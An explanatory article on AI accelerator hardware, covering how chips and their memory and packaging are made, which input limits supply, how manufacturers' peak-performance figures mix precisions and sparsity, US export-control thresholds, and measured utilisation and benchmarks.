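# Supply constraints and published specifications of AI accelerator hardware

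## How an AI accelerator is built and how its output is counted

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Large AI models run on thousands of these chips at once, so the number of accelerators in the world and the speed of each limit how large a model a company can train and how many people it can serve. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of their combined computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since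 2024.

These figures are outside estimates. Chip companies publish detailed specifications for each product but seldom say how many they sell, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips, does not disclose its packaging capacity. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much computing capacity exists, and how much there will be next year, by combining data sheets, benchmark runs, company accounts, and customs and power records.

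### From design to data centre

Engineers designing an Nvidia accelerator start with a list of requirements, turn it into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use specialised software to translate that model into a physical layout. They design for one manufacturing process, using data the factory supplies about it. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the design time for a leading AI chip at a year or longer. Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators too. Google has long worked with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, uses outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's methodology for its component estimates. Because of these partnerships, the best financial clues to TPU volumes are in Broadcom's accounts, not Google's.

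TSMC then fabricates the design on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Its machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material the developed pattern leaves uncovered. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, until the transistors and wiring are complete. The finest features need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Cutting the finished wafer yields the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. One wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies, but defects ruin many others. Epoch AI puts the typical share of good dies at 50% to 85% for advanced processes, and the share falls as dies get larger.

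Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. HBM is the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that it made up about 60% of the roughly $52 billion spent on components for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD accelerators in 2025. Each generation tends to have more HBM than the last. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

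The memory stacks go to TSMC, which places them beside the logic dies on an interposer, a layer of silicon wiring that lets the parts exchange data quickly. TSMC then mounts the assembly on a base. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). A failure at this stage wastes the good logic die and memory in the package.

Very few firms can do any of this work. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of the chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, HBM scores 4,174, and advanced packaging scores 8,100, which a single firm with 90% of the market would produce by itself. If one of these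 suppliers falls behind, chip designers have few or no alternatives.

After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, manufacturers mount the package on a circuit board, the boards in servers, and the servers in racks. A data centre adds networking, cooling and power supply. With this overhead, a site typically draws about twice the combined thermal design power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*. Thermal design power is the heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling must be able to remove at full load. The database counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install, so some of the capacity in it is not yet running.

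### How long the steps take

A company records a chip's sale weeks or months after the factory work is done. In an analysis of 2025 supply, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC fabricates the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. For a chip that ships in mid-May, TSMC would therefore fabricate the logic die in late January and package it in the second half of March.

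The 8-week figure is the same across Epoch AI's publications, but the 16-week figure for logic is not. Epoch AI's answers to common questions about its component data give 12 weeks, and the methodology for the same data gives 10, with a range of 8 to 14. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions. The 10 weeks start when the wafer is completed, to match how TSMC reports revenue, so they exclude the long time the wafer spends in the factory before then. All of these numbers are typical durations from industry sources, not TSMC's production records, and actual durations vary by chip and by quarter.

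The choice of lag affects any comparison of quarterly sales with quarterly factory output. A 16-week lag is longer than a quarter, so all the logic in this quarter's sales would date from earlier quarters. With a 10-week lag, Epoch AI assigns 77% of it to the previous quarter and 23% to the current one. When factories are expanding quickly, comparing sales with the capacity of too late a quarter makes a component look more plentiful than it was. Unsold stock can make the lag much longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks were probably meant for Chinese customers once the US approved the exports.

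### Operations, precision and memory bandwidth

The basic measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. An operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts, and a teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion of these per second. Specifications give peak performance, the rate the chip would reach if all its arithmetic units worked without pause.

A peak figure is hard to interpret without its precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the rate. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists Nvidia's H100 at 989 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Over the past decade, AI developers have learned to use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and part of the growth in advertised speed comes from that change. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce precision further.

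The arithmetic units can only work on data that has reached them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its logic, and for the H100 it is 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing one specification by the other gives a useful threshold:

1,979 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 590 operations per byte

A calculation that performs fewer than about 590 operations on each byte it fetches from memory leaves some of the H100's arithmetic units idle. A language model writing text for one user falls far below this threshold. For each word fragment it produces, it reads its stored parameters from memory and does about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, so the model does about two operations per byte. Serving hundreds of users together allows more operations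 for each parameter read. Training processes large batches of text at once and usually gets much closer to the arithmetic limit.

### The H100-equivalent and what it hides

The usual unit for adding up chips of different speeds is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip counts alone can understate growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the mix shifted towards faster models.

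The calculation of H100-equivalents leaves out memory. Nvidia built the H200 around the same logic die as the H100, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. When memory bandwidth limits speed, the H200 can produce up to 43% more text per second than the H100.

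Fixing the count at 8 bits causes a different distortion by understating chips that also have a 4-bit mode. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of 9,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits, which implies about 4,500 at 8 bits, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so for a model that works acceptably at 4 bits, one B200 has the peak performance of about 4.5 H100s, twice the standard count.

Epoch AI calls its unit an imperfect proxy, and in November 2026 it published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. (Inference means running a trained model.) The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with a context of 262,000 tokens, or word fragments, already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process per request. Each request has its own stored context, which the chip must read separately even when it serves many users together, so the result depends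 heavily on memory. The Russian technology site iXBT gave details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this index, one GB300, a version of Nvidia's B300, has 8 times the capacity of an H200, far more than its lead in peak 8-bit operations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for such work in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak computing power. Over the preceding year, the world's capacity for such work had grown 4.6-fold, while peak 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

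The index is calculated from specifications and ignores how mature each chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Comparisons between chips would still hold if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but a check on one chip can't show whether they do.

Epoch AI also counts memory bandwidth separately, but this helps only for chips that use HBM. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's accelerator, which keeps its memory on the logic die. It has no HBM bandwidth but moves data at 150 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a B200.

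### From chips to total compute

Forecasts of AI hardware rest on a simple identity:

total compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real workload achieves. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. The total is 10,000 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An error in any factor changes the total in proportion. If utilisation is really 30%, the total is a quarter lower.

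The evidence for each factor differs in kind and quality. Peak FLOP/s comes from manufacturers' specifications and is the easiest to find. The number of chips is mostly inferred from financial data. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides reported revenue among products, then divides each product's share by its estimated average price, so a price estimate that is 10% too high gives a count about 9% too low. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Component counts and customs records can be used to check the estimates.

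Utilisation has to be measured. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes small tests that isolate arithmetic, memory and networking, and larger ones that run whole models and record the tokens each chip processes per second. Time means the length of a training run, which developers sometimes disclose, or, for a country's or company's whole stock of chips, how long they have been switched on. Power and data centre records can help establish how long that is. Epoch AI's totals include retired chips, but recent sales are so large that the effect is probably small.

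Because the factors multiply, analysts can split past growth among them. Epoch AI, as cited by IAPS, attributed about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs. These shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold increase would correspond to about 6.3 times as many chips, each 3.5 times as fast, running 4.6 times as long. Growth from longer runs is the hardest to extrapolate, since a company cannot keep lengthening them without delaying the finished model.

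### When one input sets the limit

An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging, so whichever runs out first limits the number of chips that can be made. Economists call this the binding input. In the invented example below, each chip needs two logic dies, one package and eight stacks of HBM.

| Input | Supply in one quarter | Output per unit of supply | Chips it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,000 wafers | 42 good dies per wafer, enough for 21 chips | 210,000 |
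| Packaging | 12,000 wafers | 15 packages per wafer | 180,000 |
| Memory | 1,200,000 stacks | one chip per 8 stacks | 150,000 |

Memory supply limits output to 150,000 chips, so more logic wafers would not increase it. If memory makers raised their output by half, there would be enough stacks for 225,000 chips, but production would rise by only a fifth, to 180,000, because packaging would then be the limit. A forecast based on memory alone would be 45,000 chips too high.

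Chip designers can also change which input limits production, without any change at the factories. If the next model used twelve memory stacks instead of eight, the original memory supply would be enough for only 100,000 chips, though each might be more useful. Actual chips differ in memory, die size, packaging and yield, so Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* warns that chip counts alone do not show which input is the constraint. Epoch AI estimates that packaging was the constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory was by the second half of 2025. Electricity can also be the limit, since finished accelerators stay in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power.

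## What manufacturers' specifications say and leave out

Copying the largest number from a datasheet can overstate a chip's speed by a factor of two or four. Manufacturers decide which precision to advertise, whether to assume a shortcut called sparsity, and what to count as one chip. These choices have changed over the past decade.

### From 3,958 to 989

On its H100 product page, Nvidia lists a top rate of 3,958 teraFLOPS beside the label "FP8 Tensor Core", which is marked with an asterisk. FP8 is a floating-point format with 8 bits per number, and tensor cores are the units that multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in a neural network. In a footnote to a datasheet for the same chip, Nvidia says that rates with an asterisk assume sparsity and that the chip is half as fast without it.

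A sparse matrix contains many zeros. Multiplying by zero is wasted work, and the H100 can skip it if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The tensor cores then finish in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Trained models don't normally have zeros in this pattern. Developers would have to set half the parameters to zero and then try to recover the lost accuracy, so for most models the dense rate, which assumes no skipping, is the better guide. Two steps lead from the headline figure to the dense 16-bit rate:

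3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second (8-bit, dense)

1,979 ÷ 2 ≈ 989 trillion operations per second (16-bit, dense)

Both results also appear on Nvidia's page, where 1,979 is the sparse 16-bit rate and 989 is the sparse rate for TF32, a format Nvidia offers as a faster substitute for 32-bit numbers. An unlabeled figure of "1,979 TFLOPS" could therefore be either the dense 8-bit rate or the sparse 16-bit rate.

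The name H100 also covers several products. The figures above are for the SXM version, a module for AI servers. The version on a standard PCIe card has a sparse 8-bit rate of 3,026 teraFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the SXM. For a third version, the NVL, Nvidia (2023) listed 7,916 teraFLOPS and 188 gigabytes of memory, but those figures were for two cards joined by a bridge, according to a footnote in Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Nvidia now lists figures for a single card, 3,341 teraFLOPS and 94 gigabytes. The memory per card is unchanged, but the rated speed is 16% lower than the earlier 3,958 teraFLOPS per card.

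A peak rate is the result of a multiplication, and no one has to run the chip to get it. AMD publishes enough about its MI355X to reconstruct one. The chip has 1,024 matrix cores and a peak clock of 2.4 billion cycles per second. If each core does 1,024 operations per cycle, the total matches AMD's dense 16-bit rate of 2.5 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 1,000 teraFLOPS):

1,024 cores × 1,024 operations per cycle × 2.4 billion cycles per second ≈ 2,517 trillion operations per second

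The calculation uses the highest clock speed. A chip that reaches its power or temperature limit slows down, and AMD does not list the speed the MI355X can sustain.

### Sparse, dense and 4-bit headlines

Halving the sparse rate does not always give the dense rate. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 16-bit rates for Amazon's Trainium3 of 2,517 teraFLOPS sparse and 671 dense, a ratio of almost four. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia lists 4-bit rates of 50 petaFLOPS for inference and 35 for training. Nvidia's footnotes identify the inference rate as sparse and the training rate as dense, a ratio of about 1.4.

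Comparisons between chips often mix sparse and dense rates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported Rubin's 50 petaFLOPS as five times the rate of the GB200, a Blackwell product. Nvidia's GB200 page lists 4-bit rates that work out to 20 petaFLOPS sparse and 10 dense per GPU, so the fivefold gain compares Rubin's sparse rate with the GB200's dense rate. The gain is 3.5-fold if both rates are dense and 2.5-fold if both are sparse. The chip analysis site xpu.pub compared Rubin's 50 petaFLOPS with 40 for AMD's new MI455X. AMD does not label its figure as sparse, and it is about 15% higher than Rubin's dense rate of 35.

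Headline figures have also moved to 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the newer formats give each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor. Nvidia led with 8-bit rates for the H100 but with 4-bit rates for Blackwell and Rubin. Google has made the same change. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 4-bit peaks of 12.6 petaFLOPS for the TPU 8t and 10.1 petaFLOPS for the TPU 8i, but no peaks at 8 or 16 bits.

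Switching to lower-precision numbers can account for much of an advertised gain. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* reports that a TPU 8t pod, a cluster of 9,600 chips, has nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation's pod. The new pod peaks at 121 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS) at 4 bits. The older pod peaks at 42.5 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, its lowest precision, so the ratio is 2.8. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit numbers double the matrix units' throughput, so at 8 bits the gain would be only about 1.4-fold.

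The largest performance gains Nvidia advertises combine several changes. For example, it advertises its GB300 rack as having 50 times the "AI factory output" of H100-generation systems. Nvidia gets this figure by multiplying a projected tenfold gain in speed per user by a projected fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt, using 4-bit numbers for the GB300 but 8-bit numbers for the H100. Peak dense 8-bit throughput per GPU rose only 2.5-fold.

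### What counts as one GPU

The H100 has one logic die in one package, so counting dies or packages gives the same number of GPUs. A Blackwell package contains two large dies, and Nvidia calls the whole package one GPU. For Rubin, Nvidia planned to count dies instead, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. A rack with 72 packages would have been counted as 144 GPUs and named NVL144. At Rubin's launch in January 2026, Nvidia went back to counting packages and called the rack NVL72. A 2025 forecast of Rubin GPU sales may therefore be twice as high as a later forecast for the same number of packages.

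Product names can cause the same error. "GB200" can refer to a board with two GPUs and a CPU, for which Nvidia lists 20 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit performance, or 10 per GPU. Each chip of Google's current TPU, Ironwood, contains two smaller dies, or chiplets. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* explains that Google's programming framework JAX treats each chiplet as a separate device, so it reports eight devices on a four-chip machine.

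### Specifications from the P100 to Rubin

The table gives dense peak rates in TFLOP/s from the manufacturers' pages, including those for the P100 (Nvidia, 2016), the Nvidia V100 and the AMD MI455X. The GB200 and GB300 values are rack totals divided by 72, then halved where Nvidia gives only a sparse rate. A dash means the chip has no faster floating-point mode at that precision.

| Chip | Year | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | HBM | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
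|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | – | – | 16 GB | 0.73 | 300 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | – | – | 16 or 32 GB | 0.9 | 300 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2024 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 GB | 8 | not listed |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | 2025 | 83 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 GB | 8 | not listed |
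| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 | not listed |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | not listed | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 GiB | 7.4 | not listed |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 183 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 144 GiB | 4.9 | not listed |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 315 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 | 432 GB | 23.3 | not listed |

The most serious gap is power consumption, because anyone who estimates a data centre's chip count from its electricity supply needs that figure. Nvidia listed it for its older chips, and AMD lists 1,400 watts for the MI355X, but neither company's page gives a figure for its 2026 chip. Outsiders have filled some of the gaps. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* gives 1,200 watts per GPU for the GB200, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 1,400 for the GB300. For Ironwood, xpu.pub infers about 1,000 watts per chip from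 Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts.

Memory sizes are not fully comparable either. Google and Amazon use gibibytes (GiB), which are 7% larger than gigabytes. The GB300 figure is the memory available to software, about 10 gigabytes less than the 288 usually quoted for the chip.

Manufacturers also revise their figures. At Rubin's launch, Tom's Hardware gave the chip's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, but by late October 2026 Nvidia's page listed 19.2, a cut of 13%. The reduction matters most for text generation.

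### Separating precision from silicon

Nvidia (2022) broke down the H100's sixfold speedup over its predecessor, the A100. The H100 has 22% more processing blocks, each block does twice as much work per clock cycle, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. Together these changes make the chip 3.2 times as fast at the same precision. The rest of the speedup comes from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed again.

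When the P100 came out, developers typically trained models with 32-bit numbers, according to an Nvidia technical overview of the chip. The GB300's 4-bit rate is about 1,400 times the P100's 32-bit rate. Dividing by eight to adjust for the smaller numbers leaves a gain of about 180-fold. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is 118-fold.

Only part of that 118-fold gain came from better manufacturing. The V100, the first Nvidia chip with tensor cores, had six times the P100's 16-bit rate, while its ordinary 32-bit rate rose by only 48%. Most of the 16-bit increase came from dedicating circuits to matrix multiplication. Later chips also contain more silicon and draw more power, so performance per chip has risen faster than performance per watt.

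Chip designers have recently concentrated on low-precision arithmetic. From the GB200 to Rubin, the dense 8-bit and 4-bit rates rose 3.5-fold, but the 16-bit rate rose only 1.6-fold. From Trainium2 to Trainium3, Amazon nearly doubled the 8-bit rate but raised the 16-bit rate only from 667 to 671 teraFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* interprets this as a bet that customers will train and run models at 8 bits.

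AMD's transistor counts help separate the two effects. The count rose 1.7-fold, from 185 billion in the MI355X to 320 billion in the MI455X. The 16-bit rate doubled and the 4-bit rate quadrupled, so the rate per transistor rose by about 16% at 16-bit and about 130% at 4-bit.

As a result, halving the number of bits no longer reliably doubles the rate. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents by the usual 8-bit measure but only 4 for a developer who still trains with 16-bit numbers. Developers therefore get the full benefit of the recent growth in H100-equivalents only if they can use 8-bit numbers throughout.

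### Trends per chip and per dollar

Most estimates of long-run trends in chip performance come from datasheets. Epoch AI maintains a database of over 180 accelerators. It started with chips used to train notable AI models, then added others clearly built for machine learning. It takes speed, die size and similar details from datasheets, and release prices from news coverage and price archives. Many fields are empty because the manufacturer never published the value.

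*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) uses this database and finds that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Rahman measured each trend at a fixed precision, so neither includes the additional gain from switching to fewer bits. The data also predate Rubin and Trainium3, whose designers put little of their effort into 16-bit speed.

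Estimates of price-performance, the peak FLOP/s that a dollar buys, vary more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a current headline rate of 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. Other published rates include 37% and 32% a year. The 32% rate, a doubling every 2.5 years, is older and describes 32-bit performance in GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, many of them gaming cards. Epoch AI's analysis behind the 49% rate is detailed enough to show how much choices like these affect the estimate.

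Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the bits per number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This cancels the proportional gain in speed from halving the bits, but it still favors chips that gain more than that at low precision. By this measure, the GB300 offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. But its 8-bit and 16-bit rates are the same as the GB200's, and Epoch AI's figures imply a price about 13% higher, so a buyer who cannot use 4-bit numbers would get about 12% less performance per dollar from the GB300.

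The choice of period matters even more, because the series covers only 12 quarters and one major change of Nvidia generation. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over spending, so moving the start or end date by a year would change the result a great deal. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which includes a rate of 37% but just excludes 32%.

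Adjusting for inflation has a small effect. Without it, the 49% would be 45%.

Epoch AI also weights chips by sales, whereas a trend fitted to a list of chips counts every model equally. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar but accounted for $1.6 billion of roughly $60 billion in spending. The GB300 offered 2.3 times and accounted for $32 billion. The weighted figure is the average performance per dollar that buyers got. A trend among the best chips instead shows what a buyer could get if free to choose any chip.

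Even then, the prices are not equivalent. Epoch AI uses sale prices for Nvidia, which include Nvidia's profit, and procurement costs for Google and Amazon, which make chips mainly for their own data centres. An outside customer would probably pay more for a TPU than the $1.6 billion total implies.

### Specifications as legal thresholds

Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, calls it total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's dense peak in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits per number, at whichever precision gives the highest result. For the H100:

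1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit rate gives almost the same answer, 15,824. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

296 × 8 = 2,368

Nvidia has designed several chips around such limits. The first US rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded both a processing threshold equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second on connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test and controlled any data centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also restricted slower chips based on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres.

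The H20 fell just below these limits. One started at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's was 2,368. Another covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 met that TPP threshold, but its density was 2.9 on a die of 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's.

Neither test covered memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, both more than the H100 has, so it could generate text faster than an H100 when bandwidth was the limit. Its TPP per dollar was a third of the H100's, but Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. The US began requiring licences for the H20 that April, and spending fell to $0.2 billion by the third quarter.

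The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,920 and a bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second. Its TPP is calculated from SemiAnalysis's figure of 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second.

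BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of these chips to China, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A third-party laboratory in the US must verify each product's performance before export, and the exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient. A separate 25% tariff applies when the chips enter the US on their way to foreign customers. China may receive at most half as many chips as US customers buy, according to iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*.

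In November 2026, BIS extended the controls to remote access. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists no change to the H200 review policy among the rule's highlights. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between connected sites.

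The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold to about 750 H100s or H200s. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it. A GB300 has a TPP of 60,000, so 200 are enough. Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, so the limit is about 86 GPUs, slightly more than one rack.

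## What chips deliver when measured

The peak rates behind export thresholds and H100-equivalents assume that a chip's arithmetic units never stop. In practice they are idle much of the time, and for some training runs outsiders can work out how much. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 H100s. The run took 72 days and about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. At their dense 16-bit peak, the chips could have done far more in that time:

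16,000 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Utilisation was therefore about 40%. These are round numbers, and if the true total was 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, utilisation was only 36%.

Much of the shortfall occurs because arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives from the chip's own memory and, in a large run, until results arrive from other chips. When a chip fails, the whole run may stop until engineers restart it from a saved copy. The calculation above divides by all 72 days, so any such stoppages lower the utilisation figure. Software also affects performance. Google Cloud warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without changes.

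The Llama figure is two years old and describes 16-bit training. The main training benchmark of 2026 provides no newer figure, because companies report how long a run took rather than what share of peak throughput they reached. Peak throughput is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that has since switched to them would need to train twice as fast to stay at 40% of peak.

### The memory limit on generating text

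Utilisation can be far lower when a model generates text for one user, which takes up only a tiny part of the 590 8-bit operations, or 295 16-bit ones, that an H100 can do for each byte it reads. Suppose the chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits, which fill 70 of its 80 gigabytes. It has to read all of them to produce each token:

3,350 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes per token ≈ 48 tokens per second

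Faster arithmetic cannot raise that limit. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so at 48 tokens per second the chip performs 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its 8-bit peak.

Users served at the same time share each read of the parameters, but each user's stored context, called the KV cache, takes up memory and must also be read. The table shows the effect in an invented example where each user's context takes half a gigabyte. The example assumes perfect software and ignores the arithmetic done on the context.

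| Chip | Users | Data read per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 70.5 GB | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| H100 | 20 (memory full) | 80 GB | 42 | 840 | 6% |
| H200 | 1 | 70.5 GB | 68 | 68 | 0.5% |
| H200 | 20 | 80 GB | 60 | 1,200 | 8% |
| H200 | 142 (memory full) | 141 GB | 34 | 4,800 | 34% |

Going from one user to 20, which fills the H100's memory, raises the chip's total output almost 18-fold and slows each user's output by only 12%.

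The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of memory. If arithmetic were the limit, the two chips would generate text at the same speed. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay on an investment firm's site, reports that the H200 achieves up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The H200 has only 1.43 times the bandwidth, so its larger memory capacity probably helped too, by making room for more users. The gain is much smaller than the almost sixfold gain in the table. One likely reason is that operators often split a model across several chips, which leaves each H100 with more free memory than in the example.

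Memory capacity can also determine whether a server can run a model at all. According to Wing, running Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits requires about 1,053 gigabytes. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, but eight H100s have only 640, so an operator with H100s would have to use fewer bits or add a second server.

When a chip reads a user's prompt, it processes many tokens together, so one pass through the parameters serves all of them and arithmetic usually limits the speed. Engineers call this stage prefill and the generation of new tokens decode. Because the two stages are different kinds of work, a chip's measured speed depends on the lengths of the prompts and answers in the test.

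### MLPerf

The longest-running public tests are the MLPerf benchmarks, which the industry consortium MLCommons organises. Chip makers, cloud companies and server manufacturers run the tests on their own systems, with software they have tuned, and submit the results for peer review. In MLPerf Training, the score is the time a system takes to train a given model to a target quality. According to MLCommons (2026), the June round included 95 systems with 13 kinds of accelerator. The round added two models, including DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

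*MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported that Nvidia's largest system in the November round had 10,240 GPUs. Google trained a model to the benchmark's target in 1.70 minutes on 8,192 of its Ironwood TPUs. That run took about 230 chip-hours, compared with about 28 million for Llama 3.1 405B, so it can't show how much time a two-month run would lose to failures.

Google also reports 96% efficiency in scaling up to 4,096 chips. This is performance per chip relative to a smaller system, not utilisation. If the smaller system ran at 30% of peak, the larger one would run at about 29%.

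Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, said the company's platform was the fastest in every test and the only one with results in all of them. Outsiders don't know how competitors would have done in the tests they skipped.

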